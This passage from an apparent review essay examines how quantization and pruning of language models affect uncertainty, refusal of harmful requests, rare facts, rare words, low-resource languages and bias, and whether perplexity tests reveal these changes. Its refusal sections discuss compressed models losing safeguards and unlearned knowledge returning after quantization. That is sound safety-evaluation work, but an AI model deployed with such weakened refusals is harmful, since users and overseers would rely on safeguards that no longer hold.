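| QuaRot, 4-bit weights and activations | 22.0%, 5.65 | 45.8%, 3.20 | 66.5%, 2.54 |

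Quantizing only the weights had little effect, enlarging the average set by at most 0.24 options across the nine models in the main comparison. Quantizing the activations as well left Llama 2 7B with sets that contained nearly every option, while the 70B model's average set grew by only 0.37 options.

### Where accuracy and uncertainty came apart

The benchmark's main claim is that accuracy and uncertainty can change separately. With AWQ, Llama 2 13B's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 59.6% to 61.2%, but the average size of its prediction sets also grew, from 2.83 to 3.13 options. The accuracy gain is small enough to be noise on 1,000 test questions. The growth in set size is less likely to be noise, and an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed it.

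The second example is weaker. Pruning half of Llama 3.1 8B's weights with Wanda cut its accuracy on general knowledge from 62.9% to 46.0%, while the average set grew only from 2.98 to 3.09 options. These sizes average the results of two ways of building the sets. With the simple threshold described above, the sets grew from 2.54 to 2.89 options. With the other rule, which adds options in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold, they shrank from 3.42 to 3.29. The original model's sets under that rule included the right answer 93.5% of the time, more than the 90% target required, so they were larger than necessary. The paper also lists different accuracies for the pruned model under the two rules, 48.7% and 43.2%, though both should use the same predictions.

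Other entries suggest errors in the calculations. Valid sets would have included the right answer to close to 90% of questions. On general-knowledge questions, the unmodified Qwen3-32B's sets included it only 65% of the time, and one pruned Qwen3-8B's sets about 12% of the time, so the set sizes for these models mean little.

In the benchmark, uncertainty could also jump suddenly as pruning increased. On reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B's sets under the simple rule grew only from 1.13 to 1.41 options as Wanda removed up to 40% of the weights, then reached 2.24 at 50%. In this case, measuring accuracy would also have revealed the problem, because it fell from 81.1% to 61.8% in the last step.

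The benchmark does not report perplexity. As with the pruned reasoning models, a strict perplexity test would probably have rejected the heavily pruned versions. The 4-bit Llama 2 13B is more worrying, because models of this kind often pass a test that allows perplexity to rise by 5%.

### Resetting thresholds after compression

A developer can restore the 90% guarantee by setting a new threshold on the compressed model, but this doesn't make the answers as useful as before. Shihab and colleagues removed half of the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B with SparseGPT and had it sort texts into 14 categories. The answer sets met the guarantee but contained 10.1 categories on average. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it changes all the scores by the same factor and can't restore lost distinctions between categories. When the researchers protected the weights that most affected these scores from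 pruning, the average fell to 8.6 categories and accuracy rose from 34.7% to 36.6%.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in systems that answer only when they are confident enough. Error rates stayed below the chosen limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits because the evaluators set the confidence threshold separately at each precision. Quantization had more effect on the share of questions the models answered. A threshold carried over from the original model would not guarantee that errors stay below the limit, so a developer who compresses a model needs to reset it using labelled questions from the intended use.

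## Refusal after compression

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and people who compress such a model need to know whether it still does. Perplexity is a poor test of this. Kaya, citing Qi and colleagues (2025), notes that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Harmful requests are also rare in the Wikipedia articles and web pages that evaluators use to measure perplexity.

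Suppose a model always picks the most likely token. It declines a harmful request because the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.55 and the first word of a compliant reply has 0.45. If quantization changes these to 0.48 and 0.52, the model complies. The NLL of the refusing word rises by only 0.14 nats, and a Wikipedia article contains no such request, so the change does not affect the perplexity score. Even if one token in 10,000 were such a choice, perplexity would rise by about 0.001%.

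This explains how perplexity could miss a change in refusal. How often it does so in practice is harder to establish.

### Early studies

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) were among the first to object that developers of compression methods checked perplexity and neglected safety. They examined 144 original and compressed versions of Llama 2 and its fine-tuned variant Tülu 2. They measured toxicity, social bias, dialect and truthfulness, but not refusal.

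Toxicity scores improved as heavy pruning ruined the models. With the simplest pruning method, toxicity fell almost to zero because the models no longer produced recognizable language and the classifiers rated nonsense as harmless. In this case perplexity exposed a misleading safety score, which is one reason Xu and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity and safety scores together.

They also found that an overall bias score could hide changes for particular groups. Quantizing Llama 2 13B to 8 bits raised its bias score for age by 9.4 points but lowered its score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. Quantization otherwise mostly preserved the models' behaviour, while pruning often did not. Hong et al. (2024) reported a similar pattern in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. A 4-bit model remained as trustworthy as its original, but 3-bit quantization and 50% pruning did damage that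 tests on harmless tasks could not reveal.

### Refusal with a compressed cache

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured refusal directly in 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the KV cache. The first figure in each cell below is perplexity on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles. The second is the share of 520 openly harmful requests from the public test set AdvBench that the model refused.

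| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.73, 99.0% | 7.74, 99.0% | 7.85, 98.8% | 11.7, 98.3% | 2,589, 8.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.02, 98.1% | 10.02, 98.1% | 10.25, 98.5% | 12.0, 97.3% | 99.6, 49.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.30, 91.9% | 5.30, 91.5% | 5.45, 88.5% | 6.66, 74.6% | 225, 16.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.22, 63.1% | 5.22, 63.3% | 5.37, 61.9% | 7.04, 63.5% | 138, 17.7% |
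| Yi-1.5-34B | 4.59, 94.8% | 4.59, 95.2% | 4.73, 93.8% | 11.0, 94.4% | 18,068, 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 6.86, 93.8% | 6.86, 94.2% | 7.50, 91.9% | 62.1, 47.7% | 94,349, 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.71, 98.8% | 3.71, 99.0% | 4.09, 99.0% | 13.5, 98.1% | 9,941, 1.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.70, 72.7% | 3.70, 73.3% | 4.08, 72.7% | 9.55, 77.5% | 396, 6.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.43, 93.1% | 6.43, 92.9% | 7.18, 94.4% | 31.0, 96.3% | 1,634, 40.6% |
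| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.54, 96.9% | 5.55, 96.9% | 6.60, 93.5% | 27.4, 55.8% | 811, 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.52, 99.0% | 6.90, 99.0% | 44,985, 10.0% | 69,767, 19.4% | 52,878, 20.2% |

The paper concludes that cache quantization can "silently destroy safety alignment", but these figures give little support for the word "silently". Whenever the refusal rate fell by more than four points, perplexity rose by at least 25%. A test with a 5% tolerance would have rejected all of those models.

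The damage from compression showed up in perplexity most clearly with Qwen2.5-7B. With a 6-bit cache, its perplexity jumped to 1,803. The model lost not only its refusals but also much of its ability to follow instructions, and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 69.5% to 16.8%.

The paper's main example of a silent loss is Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache. Perplexity rose by only 3%, yet the paper reports that the model lost 15.2% of its refusals. That figure includes requests that the original model refused and the quantized model answered, but not those that changed in the opposite direction. The published rates imply that the model lost 50 refusals and gained 44, so new refusals offset most of the loss. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten, so a net loss of six is not evidence of a real decline. With a 3-bit cache, Mistral-7B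 lost 17.1% of its original refusals but refused slightly more requests overall.

Yi-1.5-9B is a better example. Its perplexity rose by 2.8% when the model was compressed to 4 bits. It stopped refusing about 26 harmful requests and began refusing eight others, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, its refusal rate rose from 44.1% to 47.2%.

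The paper also gives a geometric reason why refusal could weaken without perplexity showing it. Perplexity depends on all the dimensions of a model's internal values, while refusal depends on only a few. If those few carry a hundredth to a thousandth of the average energy, noise of a given size is 100 to 1,000 times larger relative to them. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on those dimensions having such low energy, and in most of these models refusal did not fail first.

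An evaluator should not rely on refusals alone either. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold, but the model refused slightly more harmful requests than before. It also refused 30.4% of safe requests that only sound dangerous, up from 7.6%. A test with only harmful requests would have made this damaged model look safer than the original.

Cache formats with the same number of bits can affect refusals very differently. An 8-bit integer cache reversed 0.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals. Two 8-bit floating-point formats, which use some of their bits for range instead of precision, reversed 7.1% and 30.3% in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Even with a good test, an evaluator who approves the weights before choosing the cache format could miss this damage.

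### Stable text quality, fewer refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether good output quality can justify skipping safety tests. The study covers 51 combinations of six models and various formats, including the 16-bit baselines. It measures quality with BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a model's output with a reference text, and with a coherence score based on sentence embeddings. None of these is perplexity, so the results do not directly test a perplexity gate.

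In nine combinations, quality fell by no more than two points or improved, while refusals fell by at least ten points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
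| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

A perplexity test might have caught the two llama.cpp formats here, since Q3_K_S and Q2_K raised perplexity by 22% and 56% in the earlier measurements of similar models. The seven AWQ and GPTQ models are more worrying, because these methods often raise perplexity by only about 5%.

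Some caution is warranted about the largest losses. Quantization rarely improves a model's writing, so a gain of eight points in BERTScore suggests that something besides rounding, such as the software or the prompt format, may have changed. The results also depend on how refusal is measured. When an AI judge labelled the replies, no Q3_K_S model's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Q3_K_S model in the table would no longer meet the ten-point threshold. On one other combination, the judge and a simple search for refusal phrases differed by 65 points. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and Kadadekar reports that using the second judge's labels left all nine classifications unchanged, but no human checked the labels.

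Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between each quality metric and each safety metric within each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This is close to what chance would produce. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would have the same sign in only about 3% of pairings, so about 35 of the 36 would have mixed signs. The result is a good reason not to infer refusal from text quality, but it does not establish that better quality means less safety in some model families.

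### Opposite shifts in small chat models

Kaya provides the most careful comparison of likelihood and refusal, though only for three small models. Quantizing to 8 bits changed many individual labels but not the overall rate of harmful replies. At 4 bits, that rate rose in one model and fell in another.

The study tested the models in two settings, first by having them continue replies that had already begun to comply, and then by having them write the whole reply to 400 prompts designed to get around safeguards. The table shows the change in the share of replies that an AI judge counted as complying. Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes are statistically significant.

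| Change after default 4-bit quantization (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Whole reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the harmful prompts before quantization and 34.8% afterwards. It did not become better at recognizing harm, since its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style also rose, by 5.7 percentage points. Its refusal rate for plainly worded safe requests hardly changed.

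For Qwen2.5-3B, the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The increase was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) by Kaya's. Much of the difference came from replies cut off by the length limit just as they began to comply, which the judge tended to count as harmless. Kaya was the only human annotator, so nobody independently checked those labels.

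Perplexity did not predict these shifts. On the original models' own replies to harmless prompts, default 4-bit quantization raised perplexity by 15% for Qwen2.5-3B and by only 4% for Llama-3.2-3B, although Llama's behaviour shifted more. A test with a 5% tolerance would have approved the Llama model. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by 30%, the most of any working format, but lowered its rate of harmful replies by only 0.7 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, MXFP4 raised perplexity and changed behaviour more than default quantization did, lowering compliance by 16.0 points.

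### Is the rounding error just noise?

A 4-bit model differs from its original by a small error in each weight. Perhaps any error of that size would push Llama-3.2-3B towards refusal and Qwen2.5-3B towards compliance. To find out, Kaya calculated the rounding error E for every weight matrix W and built several kinds of altered model:

- Three models had the same errors in a shuffled order.
- Three had random noise with the same total size.
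- One had the mirror image of the error, W − E.
- Two had the real error at half and at double its size, W + ½E and W + 2E.

The table shows the results for each model in the setting where it had shifted.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B: rise in NLL (nats) | Qwen2.5-3B: shift (points) | Llama-3.2-3B: rise in NLL (nats) | Llama-3.2-3B: shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or random, average of six | 0.164 | +0.4 | 0.066 | −1.1 |
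| Mirror image | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| Half size | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit error | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Double size | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |

The shuffled and random errors did as much damage to likelihood as the real one, but on average they barely changed compliance. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift in compliance, and enlarging the error made the shift larger. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the pattern of rounding errors, not just their size.

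The figures also suggest why likelihood is a weak signal for small errors. The original model already predicts its own replies about as well as it can, so the loss in likelihood is near its minimum at the original weights. Moving the weights in either direction makes the predictions worse, but a small move makes them only slightly worse. Refusal has no such minimum there. Halving Llama-3.2-3B's error cut the loss in likelihood by almost nine tenths but the shift in compliance by less than half. KL divergence from the original model also has its minimum at the original weights, so it should have the same weakness.

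The half-size error raised Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity by only 0.5%, so the model would pass even a test that allowed only a 1% increase, but its compliance rate fell by 5.8 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence that a strict perplexity test can miss a change in refusal. However, nobody distributes a model with half a rounding error, and the model refused more prompts, not fewer.

The six random errors used as controls are a small sample, and their individual effects on Llama-3.2-3B ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half of the real shift, so part of that shift may come from something more general than the exact pattern. The experiment does not show which layers matter.

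Examining the models' activations was not a reliable substitute for testing whether they refuse. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal. In both models, the real error moved the activations along this direction as expected, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged. Kadadekar also found that the direction itself stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ model tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

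### Why audits disagree

In some audits, quantized models refuse less. In others, they refuse more or show no change in refusal. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how models recognize danger internally, notes that compression can weaken or strengthen refusal and that the effect does not always grow as the number of bits falls.

One reason is that the audits use different requests. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that refusal stayed intact at lower precision while bias in open-ended writing got worse. Its explanation is that models refuse openly harmful requests by a wide margin. If rounding acts like random noise with standard deviation σ, the chance that it reverses a decision with margin m is

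Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit doubles the rounding step and therefore σ. A decision with a margin of 4σ has a 0.003% chance of reversing. With one bit fewer the chance is 2.3%, and with two bits fewer it is 16%. A decision that starts with a margin of only 1σ already has a 16% chance.

This fits much of the evidence. Most of the models with compressed caches refused more than 90% of AdvBench requests and changed little at 4 bits. Mistral-7B refused only 63% to begin with, so it probably had many more borderline decisions, and far more of its answers changed. Llama-3.2-3B's large shift appeared on prompts where it complied almost half the time.

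Noise alone cannot explain every result. Random noise should reverse at most half of a model's decisions, but a 2-bit cache reversed 92% of Gemma-2-9B's refusals. Errors that large either push the model in a consistent direction or break it. Kaya's controls indicate that smaller rounding errors can also push the model in a consistent direction, which depends on the build.

The build matters as well as the model. When Llama 3.2 3B was compressed with AWQ, its refusals fell by 22.7 points in Kadadekar's tests, but its compliance rose by only 1.0 point in Kaya's, which was not a significant change. With GPTQ, Kadadekar found many fewer refusals, while Kaya found 5.2 points less compliance. The two studies used different prompts and software, so both sets of results could be right. Their results are closer for llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format, which changed refusals by at most 2.7 points across Kadadekar's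 six models and caused no significant shift in either of the two models Kaya tested with it.

I give most weight to Kaya's result for the narrow claim that refusal can shift while likelihood barely changes, because the study compared rates in both directions and used suitable controls. The evidence that ordinary 4-bit models often lose refusals without a noticeable rise in perplexity is weaker, because the largest losses come from models whose perplexity had risen enormously or from Kadadekar's study, which did not measure perplexity.

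### Protecting refusals during quantization

If refusal depends on the pattern of rounding errors, developers may be able to choose a less harmful pattern. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed what the quantizer tries to minimize. Most methods keep the quantized model's outputs close to those of the chat model. Wee and colleagues also push them away from the outputs of the pre-trained model, which had not yet learned to behave safely:

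Loss = KL(chat model ‖ quantized model) − 0.75 × KL(pre-trained model ‖ quantized model)

The first term uses the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the second uses the 500 tokens where the chat and pre-trained models differ most. The quantizer needs only ordinary Wikipedia text as sample data, but the developer must have both models.

The table compares this method with OSTQuant, which it builds on, for 4-bit weights and activations. The safety score is accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safe behaviour, not a refusal rate.

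| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: perplexity, safety | Llama 2 7B: perplexity, safety | Qwen2 7B: perplexity, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 6.14, 50.3 | 5.47, 42.7 | 7.13, 61.9 |
| Chat model | 7.23, 62.6 | 6.94, 50.0 | 7.60, 69.4 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29, 57.5 | 7.28, 48.9 | 8.18, 66.5 |
| Wee and colleagues' method | 8.41, 60.1 | 7.56, 49.7 | 8.23, 66.8 |

The pre-trained models have the lowest perplexity, but their safety scores are much lower than those of the chat models. Quantization that moves a chat model back towards its pre-trained state could therefore lower both its perplexity and its safety score, and the model would then do better on an approval test based on perplexity.

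Wee and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that perplexity and safety are decoupled. Among the existing methods they tested on Llama 3.1 8B, lower perplexity nearly always went with a higher safety score. Only their own method, which deliberately trades perplexity for safety, clearly broke the pattern. Its safety score was 2.6 points higher than OSTQuant's on that model, but only 0.8 and 0.3 points higher on the other two. They also report lower vulnerability to harmful requests for Qwen2 7B, a measure that is closer to a test of refusal.

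*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* found training-free remedies for compressed caches. One is to share each scale among fewer channels, so that a few channels with very large values no longer force coarse rounding on all the others. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut the share of lost refusals in Gemma-2-9B's 2-bit cache from 92% to 3%.

The same remedy reduced the share of lost refusals in Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits only from 90% to 88%. Keeping the cache of its first two layers at 16 bits reduced the share to 2% and used 7% more memory. The paper's procedure for choosing between these remedies tests individual layers and channels on a few dozen prompts and takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor.

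## Rare facts and rare behaviours

An average over ordinary text or common test questions is a poor measure of rare cases, often called the "tail". The term can mean inputs that are rare in text, such as obscure facts, unusual words and languages with little written material. It can also mean outputs that a model rarely produces on any input, such as a dangerous reply that appears once in 100,000 conversations. An evaluator can test for losses on rare inputs by asking about obscure facts or words, but rare outputs are much harder to find.

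### Lost facts

Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) considered perplexity too general, and their paper *The Cost of Compression* was among the first to measure how compression affects stored knowledge. They removed between 10% and 90% of the weights from several older models and two chatbots, and also tested 8-bit quantization. Removing up to 30% of the weights did little harm, but performance fell rapidly above 50%. They tested factual recall directly only in the older models, such as BERT, which had to fill in a missing word in a factual statement. The chatbots answered questions that mostly test reading and common sense. The results were averages, so they could not show whether rare facts disappear first.

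Sathyanarayanan and Xu examined this in their study of 4-bit activations, where perplexity ranked nearly all the settings correctly. They gave four models the same 2,000 closed-book questions. With its best 4-bit setting, each model got 139 to 164 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before quantization, and got only 44 to 58 right that it had previously missed. Quantization therefore removed knowledge, whereas gains and losses nearly cancelled in the multiple-choice tests described earlier.

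To estimate how widely known a fact was, the researchers counted how many of the other three unquantized models could answer the question. At the best settings, models lost 43% to 51% of the facts that no other model knew, but only 6% to 9% of those that all three knew. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model, which lost 43% of the first group and 19% of the second.

A question that only one model answers correctly might be a lucky guess, which any small change could undo. Sathyanarayanan and Xu therefore measured how much probability each original model gave to the correct answer. Among answers with similar probabilities, the quantized models still lost far more of the facts that no other model knew. Each additional model that knew a fact multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46. If a fact that no other model knows has a 47% chance of being lost, its odds are 0.89. For a fact that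 all three other models know, the odds are 0.89 × 0.46³ = 0.086, or a chance of about 8%.

Such losses barely change perplexity, because obscure facts account for few of the tokens in ordinary text. In the random-noise experiment described earlier, Llama-3.2-3B originally answered 777 questions correctly. It got 227 of these (29%) wrong with the real rounding error and 506 (65%) wrong with the noise, although the two perplexities differed by only about 1%.

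Ordinary quantization, which unlike this random noise is a compression method, showed the same problem on a smaller scale. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu also stored the weights of the best 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B in 4 bits, perplexity rose by another 4.5%, from 8.36 to 8.74, but the drop in TriviaQA score more than doubled, from 5.9 to 13.3 points. Someone who allowed a 5% rise in perplexity at each step would have approved the second step.

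Quantization can also restore knowledge that a model was trained to forget. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that such models kept about 13% of the unwanted knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 54% after it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already reported this effect.

### Popular subjects can lose more

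Other evidence complicates the idea that compression removes obscure facts first. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using PopQA, a set of factual questions sorted by the popularity of their subjects on Wikipedia.

The models answered questions about popular subjects more accurately than questions about obscure ones, both before and after mild compression. But they usually lost a larger share of their accuracy on popular subjects. The difference was small with 4-bit quantization, where the share of accuracy retained in each popularity group was within 5.3 percentage points of the share retained overall. It was much larger when pruning removed a fixed number of weights from every small block of weights. The models then retained a share of their accuracy on the most obscure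 subjects that was 23 to 40 percentage points higher than the share they retained overall.

The two studies measure different things. Page views show how popular a subject is, not how often a particular fact about it is written down. The name of a famous actor's mother, for example, may be an obscure fact about a popular subject. A model may also still guess some answers about obscure people correctly, such as a likely occupation or country, after losing the knowledge itself. Wu and colleagues found no consistent order among the popularity groups on a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail.

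I think the count of other models is a better guide to which facts are fragile, because it concerns the fact itself. But it covers only four small models and one kind of quantization. An evaluator who tests only obscure subjects could miss serious losses on popular ones.

Wu and colleagues also found that mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ or pruning 30% of the weights with Wanda, made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers on PopQA wrong. Confidence in these new errors often remained fairly high, with a median of around 0.4 to 0.6 even after the researchers had adjusted the scores to match accuracy. A user therefore could not reliably find the lost facts by looking for low confidence.

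### Words that a model can write but not define

*Saying, Not Knowing* tested rare words instead of facts, using 429 English words such as "recondite" and "pusillanimous". It covered 27 published models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, each at several levels of quantization. In one task, the models had to write three sentences on a given topic and include the word. In the other, they had to define the word in one sentence.

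A program compared each definition with a list of accepted synonyms and phrases. Two AI judges then checked all 98,409 definitions and agreed with each other on 96.2%. A human reviewer agreed with each judge on 62 of 65 definitions. The program was stricter than the judges but found similar losses after quantization.

At the lowest precision, about 2.6 bits per weight, small models often kept using words they could no longer define. The original Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. The quantized version wrote that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, but also used it in a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

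The table shows five models at this level. The second and third columns compare the original with the quantized version.

| Model | Included the word | Defined it correctly | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% | 47.6% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 97% → 93% | 72% → 37% | 137.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 53% | 87% → 29% | 145.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 91% | 90% → 87% | 44.7% |
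| Qwen2.5-3B | 92% → 0% | 89% → 0% | 9.04 to 21,797 |

Including a word is easier than defining it, because the prompt supplies the word and the study did not check whether the model used it correctly. The gap between the two tasks is therefore weak evidence that quantization damages knowledge of word meanings in particular, and a comparison within the definition task is more convincing. All eight models with fewer than two billion parameters lost a larger share of their rare-word definitions than of their definitions of 100 common words, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 44% of its rare-word definitions and 12% of its common-word ones. Among the rare words, most of these models lost the rarest ones more often.

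Perplexity exposed the unusable Qwen2.5-3B build and also ranked damage well. Across nine 2-bit builds, the rise in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the loss of definitions. But no single tolerance separated the builds that kept their definitions from those that lost them. Qwen2.5-0.5B lost a fifth of its definitions, although its perplexity rose by only 25.9%. A test that allowed a 30% rise would have approved it and rejected Qwen2.5-7B, which lost less than a twentieth.

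A strict test would have rejected every 2-bit build whose perplexity the study reports, since the smallest rise was 18%. The study found no significant loss of definitions when models of at least one billion parameters used Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format that many people download by default. Granite-4.0-H-350M, the smallest model, lost 12.5% of its definitions with that format, but the study did not measure its perplexity. The study's results are therefore mainly a warning to people who accept a large rise in perplexity to run a small model on modest hardware.

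The source of a build matters too. At 2 bits, one publisher's version of Llama-3.2-1B lost 61% of its definitions and another's lost 44%. The two versions already gave different answers before quantization, so differences in how they were quantized may not explain the whole gap.

### Languages with less training text

Most perplexity tests use English text, so they provide no direct evidence about other languages. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, measured perplexity in several languages for models with fewer than four billion parameters. Quantizing the models to 3 bits with GPTQ worsened perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Perplexity can therefore reveal this damage if the evaluator uses text in the affected language.

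Perplexity may still be a poor guide to whether a repair has worked. Thomas added a small correction for each language to the quantized models. In languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, this reversed 70% to 83% of the increase in perplexity but recovered only 17% to 28% of the accuracy lost on GlobalMMLU, a set of exam questions in many languages.

Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested newer small models on exam questions in eight languages. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The table shows accuracy before and after 4-bit quantization in five of the languages.

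| Model | English | Russian | Arabic | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 57.3 → 52.4 | 51.4 → 44.7 | 36.9 → 36.2 | 35.9 → 30.4 | 13.3 → 14.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65.5 → 61.2 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 49.2 → 42.0 | 23.0 → 18.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 50.3 → 44.9 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 11.1 → 1.2 | 16.3 → 5.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 66.0 → 66.2 | 61.2 → 62.8 | 55.4 → 52.7 | 29.9 → 23.0 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

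The unequal loss is clearest in Swahili. Three models scored well above chance in Swahili before quantization, which removed 18% to 35% of that margin. The same models lost at most 10% of their margin in English. Results in other languages are less consistent. The Arabic score fell by 11.4 points in the larger Gemma model but only 0.7 in the smaller one.

Scores far below 10% mean that a model often failed to give a valid answer. Qwen 3.5 2B's sharp drop in Russian may therefore reflect a problem with the answer format more than lost knowledge of Russian. The Yoruba results provide little information about most of these models, because their original scores were already close to chance or below it.

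Translation shows larger differences. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B in a 4-bit format from bitsandbytes, using COMET, an automatic score of translation quality. Scores for translation into English fell by 0.3 points for French and 1.5 for Japanese, but by 7.7 for Bengali and 9.7 for Malayalam. In general, scores fell most for languages that the original model translated badly.

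Not every method has this effect. In the *UNICOMP* tests described earlier, 4-bit GPTQ did not clearly favour English. The calibration text, which guides the quantizer, may partly explain such differences. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared calibration text in English, in other single languages and in mixtures of languages. In one comparison, a multilingual mixture gave the lowest perplexity, though the improvement was modest.

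Even direct tests can understate the damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites work by Marchisio and colleagues (2024) in which automatic benchmarks showed an average loss of 1.7% in Japanese after quantization. When people judged the models' answers to realistic prompts, the loss was 16.0%.

### Opposite changes in different groups

Xu and colleagues found that an overall bias score can hide changes for particular groups, and this also holds for newer models. Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, which tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes about occupations. After 3-bit quantization with OmniQuant, Llama 3.1 8B's overall score barely changed, but its preference for stereotypical answers rose by about six points in the examples about men and fell by about four in those about women.

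Some of Wu and colleagues' most striking examples are weaker evidence. After pruning, one model's preference for stereotypical answers about people with Down's syndrome appeared to rise by 37.5 points, while the overall score on that test fell by 1.2. But the 95% interval for that rise ran from −17.3 to +74.4, so the data are compatible with no change. They were also looking for the worst-affected group, and the most extreme result among many small groups will often be large by chance.

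Individual answers can change even when a group's average does not. *Saying, Not Knowing* describes a study by Hua and colleagues (2026) of 50 quantized models, in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. The switches were concentrated where the original model was least certain, as were the flips on exam questions. They could matter to the people affected, but they do not by themselves show that quantization makes a model more biased.

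Testing each group separately takes many questions. If 20% of the answers about a group change, detecting a ten-point shift takes roughly 160 questions about that group alone, according to the formula of Zhuang and colleagues given earlier.

### Outputs that are rare on any prompt

Some failures have no obvious test questions because they occur only occasionally and in reply to ordinary prompts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models. Later training makes these outputs improbable but may not remove them, so compression could make some of them more likely again.

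Perplexity is computed on fixed text, so it would not reveal that a rare harmful output had become much more likely. Suppose compression raises the probability that a reply begins with a particular harmful token from one in a billion to one in 100,000. That token is now 10,000 times as likely, but the other tokens together have lost only about 0.00001 of the probability. If they share that loss in proportion, the NLL of an ordinary next token rises by about 0.00001 nats. Even if the same change occurred at every position in the test text, perplexity would rise by only 0.001%, and mean KL divergence would be about 0.00001 nats, far below that of an ordinary 8-bit build.

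Testing a model on a few hundred prompts is little better. If each reply has a one in 100,000 chance of containing a harmful output, a test with 500 replies has only a 0.5% chance of showing it. A service that produces ten million replies a day would produce that output about 100 times daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes this mismatch between the hundreds to thousands of queries that evaluators typically use and the billions that deployed models process each day.

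That study tries to predict rare failures from small tests. For each query, it estimates the probability that repeated sampling will produce the unwanted behaviour. It then measures how the highest of these probabilities grow as the set of queries gets larger, and extends the trend to the number of queries expected in use. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this accurate are useful for spotting a serious danger, but too imprecise to detect a doubling of the risk after compression.

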